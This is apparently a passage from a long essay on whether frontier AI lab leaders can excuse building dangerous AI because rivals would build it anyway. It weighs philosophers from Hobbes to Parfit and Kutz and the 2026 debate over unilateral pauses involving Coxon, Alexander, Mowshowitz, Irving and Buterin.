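Y's excuse also depends on the poisoned man already dying. Nobody has yet built an AI system that is certain to cause a catastrophe, so a lab that adds to the danger can't say the harm was already inevitable.

A simpler test of a lab's claim to be outside the group is whether the danger would disappear if every other lab stopped and this one kept building. If it wouldn't, the lab is part of the problem, even if stopping alone would change nothing. Amodei might answer that the danger would mostly disappear, because Anthropic could then go slowly and build AI safely. That may be true, but his answer relies on his confidence in Anthropic, not on his rivals' behavior.

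### What a refusal can set off

Refusing a job can matter even if someone else would take it, because a refusal can have other effects. Glover lists several for the weapons scientist. If he turns the job down, he can look for useful research instead, whereas the person who would replace him may not care about doing useful work. His refusal may also make weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite.

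Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough. The scientist may have a large family, no hope of another job and no influence over other scientists. Glover contrasts such a person with Bertrand Russell, the famous philosopher and peace campaigner, whose refusal to go along with others could have mattered a great deal.

Williams dismissed the idea that George might set an example, partly because George isn't a public figure, but the head of a frontier lab is one. If a lab head stopped and told Congress that the technology was too dangerous to build, lawmakers could hardly dismiss him as someone who didn't understand it or wanted to sell more of it. Unlike George, he also probably doesn't need the job to support his children. The features that make George's case difficult for a utilitarian are mostly missing here, so a utilitarian who tells George to take the job could consistently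 tell a lab leader to stop.

The leader could reply that he sets a better example by staying, and that if he left, he would lose his access to officials and his power to show that safety practices are affordable. We can't tell from Glover's list which effect is larger, but the list does imply that a leader who has shown that somebody else would build the models still has to consider the other effects of his choice.

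Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice changes how many others make the same choice. When people sell a currency, confidence falls and more people sell. Exit clauses like OpenAI's could cause the labs' safety policies to weaken in this way. A refusal could start a spiral in the other direction. Glover warns that it is hard to predict when spirals will start or how fast they will go, so it is hard for a leader to rule one out.

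Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that an act can matter even if it makes no difference. In 2012 she disputed Kagan's argument that harms which seem to build up imperceptibly must have a trigger somewhere. Removing grains of sand eventually destroys a heap, but there may be no single grain whose removal destroys it, and so no chance that any one person's act will be the trigger.

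In "How you can help, without making a difference" (2017), Nefsky argues that a person can help to bring about a result as long as his act isn't superfluous. His act isn't superfluous if, when he acts, the result might still not happen, partly because too few people act that way. In this sense, a person who joins a protest can help it succeed even if it would have succeeded without him.

By that standard, one lab's restraint could help bring about a joint slowdown, because the slowdown might fail for lack of labs willing to hold back. If there is no chance that the others will join, restraint can't help. But a leader who says he is working toward a joint slowdown must think it has some chance, so he has at least some reason to hold back now. That reason may be weak, and it could be outweighed if slowing down alone would put a reckless rival in front.

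Some people would refuse to take part whatever the effects. Glover takes their principle from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world, and may even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but thinks the principle can lead them to the wrong decision, because others may suffer as a result of their refusal. This criticism would be convincing if a lab leader knew that a worse lab would take his place and cause more deaths. It is less convincing if he only suspects this and would earn billions of dollars by acting on his suspicion.

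### A duty to work for the rule

Parfit thinks a person can choose the best act available to him and still fail to do what he ought to do. If he belongs to a group that could have produced something better, and he could have persuaded the group to do it, he should have. Parfit applies this to coordination problems where two people can settle on the second-best result because neither gains by changing alone. Labs racing in an assurance game are stuck in the same way. If their leaders could persuade one another to slow down, it isn't enough for each to show that racing is his best response to the others.

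Parfit also describes the kind of agreement the labs would need, in which each member promises to cooperate and the promises take effect only once everyone has made them. He thinks this rarely works in large groups because getting everyone to agree is so hard. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so group size is a poor reason for them not to try, though antitrust law may be a better one.

Sinnott-Armstrong also thinks citizens should push their governments to act on climate change, though he denies that a driver has to give up a wasteful Sunday drive. In his view, a driver may enjoy the drive while campaigning for a law that would prohibit it. The College of Charleston lecture notes *It's Not My Fault* add that he thinks it morally better not to waste gas, even though nobody is obliged to save it.

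This position is close to the defense that AI leaders give, and they may find it attractive because it lets them keep building. But Sinnott-Armstrong's driver adds almost nothing to climate change, which isn't true of a frontier lab's effect on AI risk, so the permission to continue doesn't easily extend to the lab. The duty to press for a law applies much better, because Amodei and Altman have more influence than a driver who can only vote and write to his representative. They can talk to presidents, pay lobbyists and offer Congress a draft bill.

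A lab leader who uses this argument to excuse what his company builds has to accept the duty that comes with it. Lobbying against binding limits would then be harder to excuse than training the next model, because no rival forces a company to lobby. In October, Anthropic's lobbyists promoted a bill that would have made it harder for the government to block a dangerous model, and the claim that someone else would have built Claude doesn't excuse that.

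## Complicity, fair shares and imposing risk on others

Estimating how many deaths a lab would prevent by stopping requires guessing what its rivals would do. Some philosophers avoid the guess by arguing that people can be responsible for a harm regardless of how much difference their actions make. Others argue that a person may keep doing something harmful if they are sincerely trying to change the rules.

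These arguments can provide either a justification or an excuse. A driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to the hospital has a justification, because he does nothing wrong. A driver who speeds because his speedometer is broken has only an excuse. He does something wrong, but nobody blames him much, and he should slow down when he finds out he is speeding.

AI leaders offer both justifications and excuses for building AI. If a careful lab lowers the total risk, it has a justification, and nobody has reason to stop it. A leader who says only that competition leaves him no choice is offering an excuse, and the rest of us should still try to stop him even if we don't blame him.

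### Whether rival labs share a project

Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that people usually assume they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) argues against relying on these assumptions.

Kutz instead bases accountability on what people intend. Someone who does his part toward a shared goal has a "participatory intention", and he is accountable for what the group does, however little he contributed. Suppose ten people push a stranger's car into a harbor when five could have managed it. On Kutz's view, all ten are accountable, even though the car would have gone in without any one of them.

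This applies well to people inside a lab. An engineer who makes training 1% faster is building a model together with her colleagues, so she can't disown it on the grounds that they would have finished it without her, and neither can the chief executive.

Kutz's principle fits the race between labs badly, because OpenAI's staff aren't trying to help Google's staff succeed. Marathon runners also want to beat one another, but they all want the race to take place. A leader who sincerely wishes there were no race doesn't share even that goal with his rivals. On this principle, then, a sincere preference for a joint slowdown helps to clear him of complicity in what the other labs build, though it doesn't excuse what his own lab builds.

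He may still be answerable for helping them. Kutz separately discusses cases in which one person aids another's wrong without meaning to promote it, and harms like pollution that many people cause without acting together. Amodei concedes that a lab at the front speeds up the whole field, which sounds like unintended help. The labs also have some joint projects. If several companies promote one draft bill to weaken regulation, each is accountable for the whole bill.

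A lab head's best reply is that complicity requires a wrong to be complicit in, and he thinks his staff's shared goal of building AI safely is a good one. Kutz's principle doesn't settle whether he is right, but if he is wrong, it rules out the defense that somebody else would have built the same thing.

### Many hands

After an AI disaster, the engineers could blame the executives, who could blame the directors, who could blame the investors. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejected both blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the whole group. He argued for judging each person by what they caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly.

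In a later paper, *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) criticizes the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." One person can use it to avoid blame by pointing to the next, who can do the same, until nobody is responsible.

Thompson is almost as skeptical of the excuse "I had no choice." An official who says this usually means that he didn't choose his options. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain in a storm, who must either throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still decides, and we can ask what else he could realistically have done. Perhaps regulators had to let oil companies take the greater risks of drilling in deep water, but they could have made the companies spend more on safety. A lab head may likewise be unable to end the race, but he decides how long to test a model and which bills his lobbyists support.

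Ignorance excuses an official only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be blamed for a mistake he didn't exactly foresee if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. AI leaders who warn of catastrophe can't easily plead ignorance, because their warnings show that they knew of the danger. LeCun, who thinks the danger of a takeover is overrated, could say after a disaster that he had honestly misjudged it.

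Here is how Thompson's two tests might apply to the people around a frontier lab:

| Who | What he or she controls | Likely excuse | How good it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Testing, release dates, lobbying | "Our rivals would overtake us" | May cover some of the speed, but not lobbying against limits |
| Director | Who runs the company | "Investors expect growth" | Weak, since the board can tell investors in advance that safety may come first |
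| Engineer | Her own work, and what she reports | "Someone else would write the code" | Better for a junior employee than for a senior researcher who is hard to replace |
| Investor | Whether to put in money, and how to vote | "My stake is too small to matter" | Good for someone with ten shares, poor for a company that invested billions |

Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. An AI accident would more likely involve fragmented responsibility. One manager might be responsible for skipping a test, and the chief executive for setting a deadline that left no time for it.

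Thompson admits that these individual faults can add up to much less than the harm. He therefore wants to hold people responsible for faulty structures too, if they knew of the fault and had the power to fix it. He criticizes the commission on the September 11 attacks for refusing to judge individuals. An inquiry that blamed an AI disaster on "the race" would make the same mistake.

A lab head can fairly answer that he has no authority to redesign the race. But he does have authority over his own company, where he could follow Thompson's recommendation to put particular people in charge of finding structural faults before they cause a disaster. These people should be independent and well informed, but people learn most about an organization by getting close to it, which makes independence harder. Embedded evaluators such as METR's staff at Anthropic face this problem.

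### Hobbes's condition

*Leviathan* (1651) contains what may be the oldest form of the collective-action defense. Hobbes argues that without a government to enforce promises, anyone who disarms first puts himself at the mercy of the others. Reason requires each person to give up his freedom to attack if the others will too, but he doesn't have to make himself their prey if they won't. In Hobbes's terms, the laws of nature always bind a person to want peace, but not always to act as if peace existed.

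This is a justification, since for Hobbes a man who stays armed among armed men breaks no law of nature. Few philosophers would offer more support to a lab head who holds the four premises, but Hobbes attaches conditions.

Anyone who wishes for peace has to show it through an "unfeigned and constant endeavour". A leader whose company lobbies in October to weaken the limits he campaigned for in September may be sincere, but his effort isn't constant.

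Hobbes argued that anyone who has enough security that others will keep the rules must also keep them himself, or else he is seeking war. Hobbes would probably have criticized OpenAI, which promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for evaluators but gave them less even after Anthropic had gone first.

Hobbes also says that a person who makes peace may not keep any freedom he would deny to others. Amodei's hope in 2024 that democracies would use AI to gain military superiority seems to fail this test, because he would hardly accept the same hope from China. He could reply that Hobbes lets people use every advantage of war when they can't obtain peace, but Hobbes also tells them to seek peace as far as they have hope of it. The American government has barely tried to find out whether China would accept limits.

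The analogy with Hobbes works better for countries than for companies. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, because no power stands over them. But American labs have a government over them that could enforce a slowdown. Hobbes was also thinking of people who would be ruined or killed if they disarmed, whereas a lab that slows down may only lose customers. His armed men threaten one another, while most of the people AI might kill aren't in the race.

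### More than a fair share

A lab head might say that he would gladly do his part but shouldn't have to do everyone else's. Murphy (2000) defends a principle of this kind in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*. He thinks that when other people neglect their duties, morality shouldn't demand more of a person who does his.

In one hypothetical case, two passers-by, Jane and John, find two children drowning, and each could save a child with little sacrifice. Jane saves one and John walks away. According to Horton's *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011), Murphy accepts the surprising conclusion that Jane isn't required to save the second child.

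Horton agrees that it is unfair to ask someone to do more than her share, but he thinks unfairness comes in degrees. The complaint is too weak to matter when the extra burden is small and a life is at stake, but it might be decisive when the burden is very high. The lab head's best reply is that his burden would be very high, since a pause without the other labs could cost his company billions. However, much of that loss would fall on shareholders, and everyone's life could be at stake.

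Even Murphy's more lenient view requires some sacrifice from the lab. In *The demands of beneficence* (1993), he says that each person should do as much good as possible, up to the limit of what would be required if everyone complied. Suppose, with invented figures, that a joint slowdown would cost the lab $2 billion in delayed sales, while slowing down alone would cost $20 billion because customers would leave. Murphy's principle excuses the lab from the extra $18 billion but not the first $2 billion. If slowing down alone would be futile, the lab should be ready to spend its $2 billion on something useful, such as safety research or a campaign for a law.

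A more basic difficulty is that Murphy's principle concerns the duty to do good, which is different from the duty not to endanger people. If Jane and John had pushed the children into the water, nobody would say that Jane could save one and leave the other to John. A lab head can invoke Murphy's principle only if he is more like a rescuer than like someone who pushed the children in, so he needs the influence premise to be true.

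### The duty to organize

Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, adapts a case that the philosopher Virginia Held published in 1970. Strangers in a subway car see a bully beating a defenseless passenger. The bully is stronger than any one of them, but two together could stop him. No passenger has to attack him alone. Held argued that each passenger might still be responsible for failing to turn the strangers into an organized group, even if none was responsible for failing to do what that group should have done.

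Schmid imagines a passenger who calls the police, looks around for a partner and asks the others to help, but they avoid her eyes. She isn't to blame for anything. If another passenger understands what is happening and refuses to join her, he is responsible for refusing and, because he refused, for everyone's failure to act.

A leader who has done all he can to organize a slowdown could compare himself to the woman on the train. In September Amodei did ask the other lab leaders to act together, and Altman and Musk more or less agreed. After that, no lab head could claim not to know that the others were worried. But the woman proposes something definite: stopping this man now. Leaders who agree to "pace the frontier" without naming a rate are more like passengers who agree that something should be done about violence on trains in general.

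The comparison also makes the labs look too innocent, since the passengers did nothing to start the fight. Schmid discusses another case, by Sara Rachel Chant, that is closer to a race. Three gunmen stand in a triangle, each aiming at the next, while a child nearby is dying of thirst. They could save the child if each gave up the last sip in his flask, but none can safely lower his gun. Chant thinks the three are jointly responsible for the child's death, though none is individually responsible. A lab head could hope for the same verdict, but he has more options than a gunman because labs can negotiate for months and slow down in small steps, checking after each one that the others have done the same.

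Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, comes closest of any philosopher to endorsing the whole defense. He argues that when many people are using up a shared resource, nobody has to cut back alone, because there is no reasonable expectation that voluntary restraint will save it. Instead, he writes, the obligation is "to work for and adhere to a collective scheme". On this view, a lab head who meets that obligation may keep building until there is a scheme.

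Johnson's argument depends on unilateral restraint being hopeless, which is more plausible for one herder among hundreds than for one lab among five. It also offers the labs less reassurance if the disaster may come before anyone can negotiate a collective agreement.

Kahn (2014), in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an essentially aggregative harm*, derives a similar duty from the obligation to take reasonable precautions against harms to which one would otherwise contribute, rather than from Johnson's general obligation to promote the common good, which everybody has. If Kahn is right, a lab head owes the effort because of what his lab does, and the occasional letter that would be enough from an ordinary citizen isn't enough from him.

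### Risk without consent

Most of the people AI endangers never agreed to the risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, then asks when other considerations override that right.

In ordinary risk analysis, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks. Hansson objects that this lets one person's gain offset another person's danger. A polluting factory might enrich Sweden as a whole while its neighbors bear all the health risk and receive little of the money.

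Adding up expected deaths is also less convincing for a catastrophe than for car accidents. If compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred more people will actually survive each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. It can't even out this way with a nuclear war or human extinction, because each would be a single event.

Hansson permits driving because people exchange risks. Each of us may endanger the others a little, and we all gain from a system that allows it. If he instead required each risky act to benefit the people it endangers, all traffic would have to end, because a stranger's driving is of no use to a pedestrian. If he required everyone's actual consent, anybody could veto anything, resulting in what he calls "a society of stalemates".

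But a system could be slightly better than nothing for its poorest workers even if they took all the risks and a protected upper class took most of the benefits. Hansson's final rule is therefore that nobody should face a risk unless it is part of an *equitable* social system for taking risks that works to that person's advantage. He calls the rule preliminary, and Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that philosophers have only sketched ways to decide which risks respect people's rights.

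The promised benefits of AI help justify imposing risk only on the people who will receive them. A patient who will die within a year without a new drug might reasonably accept a 10% chance of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure. A healthy child in a country that gets little from AI faces the same 10% chance for much less benefit. Neither the patient nor the child exposes an AI company's shareholders to a comparable risk in return.

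A lab head who believes the influence premise has a good answer. In the example used earlier, a careful lab's presence reduced the risk of disaster from 20% to 15%. If his lab does the same, it makes everybody safer, including the child, and he isn't trading her safety for someone else's profit. Hansson's rule might then permit his lab even though it condemns the race.

But somebody has to check the 15%, and the lab head is badly placed to do it. Hobbes says nobody is a fit judge in his own cause, and anyone who stands to profit from a verdict has taken a bribe, even if he couldn't avoid it. Outside evaluators can help with the estimate, but whether 15% is acceptable is a different kind of question. Within a country, the nearest thing to everyone's consent is a law passed by an elected legislature. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the lab heads declined to sign, would have required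 strong public support before superintelligence was developed.

### What a sincere leader owes

Suppose a leader sincerely holds all four premises. The views then compare as follows:

| View | May he keep building for now? | What else does he owe? |
|---|---|---|
| Kutz | Yes, if his lab's own project isn't wrong | To answer for everything his lab does |
| Thompson | Possibly, within his real options | To use the power he has, and fix faults he knows about |
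| Hobbes | Yes, until others will reliably stop | Constant effort, and prompt compliance once it is safe |
| Murphy | Yes, if he is a rescuer | As much sacrifice as a joint slowdown would cost him |
| Held and Schmid | They don't settle it | To propose joint action, and join when others propose it |
| Johnson and Kahn | Johnson says yes | To work for a collective scheme, and keep to it |
| Hansson | Only if everyone at risk gains and gets a fair share | Reasons that justify the risk to each person |

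The disagreements are mostly in the middle column. The leader can meet nearly all the demands in the last column by asking for specific, binding limits, accepting them when they come, letting outsiders check his claims and never paying anyone to weaken the rules. He can do this without first deciding which philosopher is right.

A leader who is sincere but mistaken is a harder case. If his lab has made the race more dangerous, he has no justification, however sincerely he believed he had one. Whether he has an excuse depends on how he came by the belief. If he invited outsiders to test it and published results that embarrassed him, he has a fairly good excuse. If he never looked closely at a belief that was making him rich, his excuse is weaker, like that of a driver who suspected his speedometer was broken and didn't have it checked.

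Conversely, a leader who cares only about money might run a lab that makes everyone safer. He would be doing nothing wrong by building AI, but he would deserve little credit, and we couldn't count on him to stop if his lab no longer made everyone safer.

An honest mistake also stops excusing what someone does next once it has been pointed out to them. If METR's staff told Amodei they had found that Anthropic's presence did more harm by speeding up its rivals than its caution did good, he could still plead ignorance for the models he had already built, but he could not use that excuse for the next one.

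## The 2026 dispute over whether to stop unilaterally

On September 8, 2026, four days before Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was "acting responsibly". Over the next three months, people who share his fear of AI argued about whether a lab, or anyone who works at one, should stop even if nobody else does. They mostly agree that AI might kill everyone, so they could examine the collective-action defense without first debating whether the danger is real.

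### One researcher left and another stayed

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* reprints his explanation of why people who fear AI still build it. He thought many at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but they believed that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This is the influence premise as Coxon understood it from his colleagues, and he called acting on it a "hubristic gamble".

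Jacob Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic when he resigned to give his warning. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had been there for four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected the pressure to race to make it do so later. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that Anthropic had been careless.

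Coxon also said that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. That belief makes it harder to trust a rival's promise to slow down.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also recommended Coxon's thread.

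Hubinger's admission is a problem for the influence premise, because a lab can be more careful than its rivals and still not know how to make the technology safe. But he and Coxon agreed on most of the facts and only one of them stayed, so those facts didn't settle what a worried employee should do.

Prominent people had left both companies over safety concerns before, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026), but Coxon's posts drew more than 125 million views. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), says that public attention to AI risk surged afterwards and that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. We can't tell whether Coxon influenced those calls, since Amodei gave other reasons for his essay.

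### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, whose essay on Moloch popularized the idea of a multipolar trap, wants a global pause. In March 2026 he published *Every Debate On Pausing AI* on Astral Codex Ten, a comic dialogue in which one speaker proposes a verified agreement with China and the other keeps replying that America can't stop alone.

That month, protesters asked the labs to commit to stopping if every other AI company in the world did. Alexander called this a reasonable request in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, though he thought such a pause very unlikely. The protesters left out Google DeepMind because Hassabis had informally agreed to something similar. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new safety policy contained no explicit commitment.

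That fall Alexander published "Against SURA". SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his definition. It covers three demands:

- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees who take it seriously must quit, even if they do safety research and think their company is better than its rivals.
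- Countries that take it seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others to keep going.

Alexander complains that people who make these demands have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. He sorts strategies into two groups. Plan A is to work for a global pause, and Plan C is everything else. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarizes the version of Plan C that Alexander hopes for:

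1. The safety-minded labs build up as large a lead over the others as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, those labs agree to pause among themselves.
3. They use the lead to make one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

The labs wouldn't need a complete theory of alignment for the third step. As Mowshowitz describes the idea, they would combine existing techniques until they could hand the research over to AI systems, whose alignment might then reinforce itself.

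Alexander prefers Plan A but expects it to fail, and he thinks Plan C accounts for a large share of humanity's chances. Plan A requires public alarm, informed politicians and ways to verify a pause, while Plan C requires labs full of people who take alignment seriously. If the most worried lab closes, or its most worried employees leave, the lead passes to people who worry less. So Alexander thinks calls for a lab to stop unilaterally damage Plan C in an attempt to make Plan A more likely, and that they may even hurt Plan A.

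How much this matters depends on how good Plan C is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 95% chance of surviving. Suppose also that a campaign for stopping unilaterally raises the chance of a pause to 15% but makes survival less likely if there is no pause.

| Chance of surviving without a pause, before the campaign | Lowest chance at which the campaign breaks even | Damage to Plan C that it can afford |
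|---|---|---|
| 75% | 73.8% | About 1 percentage point |
| 10% | 5% | Half of Plan C's chance |

Someone fairly hopeful about Plan C should therefore worry about even slight damage to it, while a pessimist has much less to lose. Alexander is hopeful, and in an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Alexander put the overall chance of doom at 25% and said a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

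### Whether it is wrong to build it at all

Mowshowitz's answer on November 2 began, "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He thinks anyone who keeps building needs a very good reason.

Mowshowitz grants what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that Plan A probably won't happen and much of humanity's hope lies in Plan C. He agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both, but he doesn't think each person has to. A campaigner can demand a pause while a researcher works on alignment. He expects, though he isn't sure, that reasonable calls for labs to stop would help even Plan C, and he thinks people who quit major labs while raising the alarm obviously help Plan A.

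He is less hopeful than Alexander about what happens inside the labs. Even if current techniques could in principle produce an AI that does alignment research, the labs might apply them badly. They might also solve alignment and still have a disastrous plan for what to do with the AI. He doesn't fully accept the view that Plan C is almost hopeless, but he respects it.

His moral objection doesn't depend on these estimates. Racing to build superintelligence under present conditions seems to him "deontologically evil", meaning it breaks a moral rule whatever its expected results. He isn't a deontologist, and he accepts that the benefits of breaking the rule could sometimes outweigh the harms. But he thinks people who break it shouldn't pretend otherwise.

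This position is more moderate than it sounds. A lab leader could accept it and keep building, much as Jim could shoot one villager to save nineteen and still think he had done something terrible. But the leader couldn't then present his company's work as an ordinary business decision that his rivals forced on him.

Alexander compared working at a lab with using its models, since customers' money also helps fund the race. Mowshowitz called the comparison confused. A person who pays for a chatbot adds very little to a lab's income, while a researcher spends all day making the next model more capable. Kutz's principle of complicity gives another reason to distinguish the researcher from the customer, because the researcher intends the lab to succeed and the customer may only want help with a spreadsheet.

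Mowshowitz also questions whether a careful lab has to lead. In his reply to Amodei's November essay, he notes that Amodei concedes a lab can set an example from second place or a tie for first. If so, Anthropic could keep much of its influence over safety practices while doing less to speed up frontier AI development. It would probably lose some influence, but the influence premise doesn't justify every month of lead Anthropic tries to gain.

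### A pause that ends if nobody follows

The next day, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, objected that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic announce that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments too. The lab would move the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if its pause didn't cause others to pause.

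The earlier payoff tables show why the right to resume matters. A lab that paces while its rivals race scores 0 instead of 1, so it loses one point in a one-round trial pause. If the rivals then join, the lab scores 4 instead of 1 in every later round. With ten rounds left after the trial, the trial is worth making if the chance that they join is above about 3%. If the lab had to keep pausing for those ten rounds whatever its rivals did, the chance would have to be above 27.5%.

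The calculation assumes that a lab can rejoin the race roughly where it left off. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September offers some support, because the company was still near the front in November. But if a single lost round could give a rival a permanent lead, even a short trial might lose the lab far more than one point.

Rivals could also keep racing and wait for the pause to end. In the prisoner's dilemma table, they would be tempted to do this because they score 5 while the first lab holds back. In the assurance table, they score 3 by racing and 4 by joining the pause, so joining would serve them better. Their response would therefore give outsiders some evidence about which game the labs are in, which outsiders can't learn from the labs' essays. OpenAI's September pause wasn't such a trial, because an accident prompted it.

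Irving also argues that "we will pause if you do" is no easier for a company to accept than "we will pause", even though it requires a sacrifice only when others make one too. A company that pauses on its own can define the pause to suit its own teams and training runs, then refine the definition with others later. A company that makes a conditional promise has to judge whether its rivals have really paused, and the evidence may be ambiguous.

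Suppose Google stopped its large training runs but kept doing small experiments, and OpenAI said it had stopped everything but wouldn't let inspectors in. To decide whether Anthropic had to keep its June promise, its executives would have to judge what their rivals were doing and how those rivals would interpret Anthropic's response. Irving thinks companies don't usually act on this kind of evidence.

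He is probably right that a conditional promise is harder to carry out, but a board might reasonably prefer one because the lab loses less if nobody joins. Inspectors could make the promise easier to carry out. If there are none yet, a lab could start with a pause it defines itself.

A more drastic proposal, *A frontier AI company should shut down*, calls for one company to stop for good and put all its resources into safety. It argues that much safety research can use existing models, and that the company could negotiate access to its rivals' newest ones. But rivals have been slow to give even nonprofit evaluators full access, and a company that sold nothing would eventually run out of money. Irving's version avoids the funding problem because the lab would keep selling its products.

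### When every lab thinks it is the careful one

In his reply, published on November 28, Buterin compares Plan C with a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he considers openly domineering. He finds Alexander's tone much wiser, but thinks the two plans are nearly the same in practice because they share the same reasoning: powerful AI is dangerous and our side is good, so our side should accelerate.

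Buterin takes part of his argument from *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, a 2010s essay in which Alexander recommended methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Careful debate is one such method because it favors whoever has better evidence, whereas violence works equally well for either side. Buterin thinks racing resembles violence in this respect. He also relies on a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

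If five labs each considered themselves the most responsible and followed Plan C, they would all race to widen their leads. None would get far enough ahead to have a lead to use for alignment work. The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes a similar camp, whose members think superintelligence is inevitable and therefore want their own company or country to build it first.

Alexander could answer, as Glover did, that a rule for everyone has to include the relevant facts. "The safest lab should lead" would be a good rule if everyone followed it. But a lab can act only on its belief that it is the safest, and its rivals may believe the same of themselves. Outside evaluators could help by comparing the labs, though so far they have worked on separate terms at each company.

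Buterin does understate one difference between the plans. Plan C includes a pause before the most dangerous step, which the entrepreneur's plan, as he presents it, lacks. But the pause comes near the end, and until then outsiders would struggle to tell a lab that planned to stop from one that only wanted to win.

According to *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander replied that he supports bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one. He also offered analogies for supporting the less bad of two companies in a race to extinction. Pace disputes these analogies and finds his position deeply distasteful.

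Alexander accepts a serious risk, because the companies would have to agree to a pause when breaking it could benefit them most. If they can do that, it is hard to see why they can't agree to a smaller pause now. The best answer is that a month's pause may be worth more later, when researchers can study models close to the dangerous ones and get more help from them. That is a good reason for a lab to save most of its lead until then, but labs that had never paused together might find it difficult to do so for the first time in an emergency.

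Plan C also needs a lead large enough to use. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is in effect following such a plan, and expects it to end up with a lead of less than a month. If so, Plan C would provide less time for alignment work than one of the 60- to 90-day waiting periods that Amodei wants to make compulsory. CA23 still thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and so accepts part of the influence premise while rejecting the strategy that relies on it.

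### Working inside, or leaving together

Joe Carlsmith's essay on restraining AI development came out in March, before this dispute. In Alexander's terms, the essay argues for preparing Plan A, though Carlsmith works for Anthropic, which might carry out Plan C.

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to pause frontier AI, calls Carlsmith a sellout in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She says, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." Carlsmith's essay is some evidence against her view, because in it he argues for controls that could restrict Anthropic, his employer. But he also has a personal reason to prefer a position that lets him keep his job until governments act, so readers should judge his arguments without relying on his good faith.

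Under a proposal from May 2026, worried employees at all the labs would sign a pledge to quit together once enough of them had signed. Until then, nobody would have to give up a job. The pledge resembles the agreement Parfit described, except that it doesn't need everyone to join.

The pledge addresses the excuse that a lab would replace anyone who left. If a lab can hire 20 good researchers a month, it can replace one in a day or two but needs 15 months to replace 300. The pledge could also meet Alexander's objection, because the careful labs wouldn't fall behind if every lab lost a similar share of its staff.

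But the most worried people probably aren't spread evenly across the labs. If 300 people left Anthropic and 30 left each of its rivals, the pledge would do just what Alexander fears. A separate threshold for each lab would prevent this, though it would also make the pledge less likely to take effect. The pledge would still do nothing about Chinese labs unless their employees signed too.

Pledging to resign is a much bigger commitment for employees than signing the July petition, and no joint walkout appears to have followed by early December.

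### Which disagreements are about facts

The writers rarely name the four premises, so some of the entries below are inferences from their arguments and, in Carlsmith's case, from his choice of employer.

| Writer | Premises he accepts | Premises he doubts or rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Part of preference, since he thinks Anthropic's staff sincerely fear a disaster | Influence and effort |
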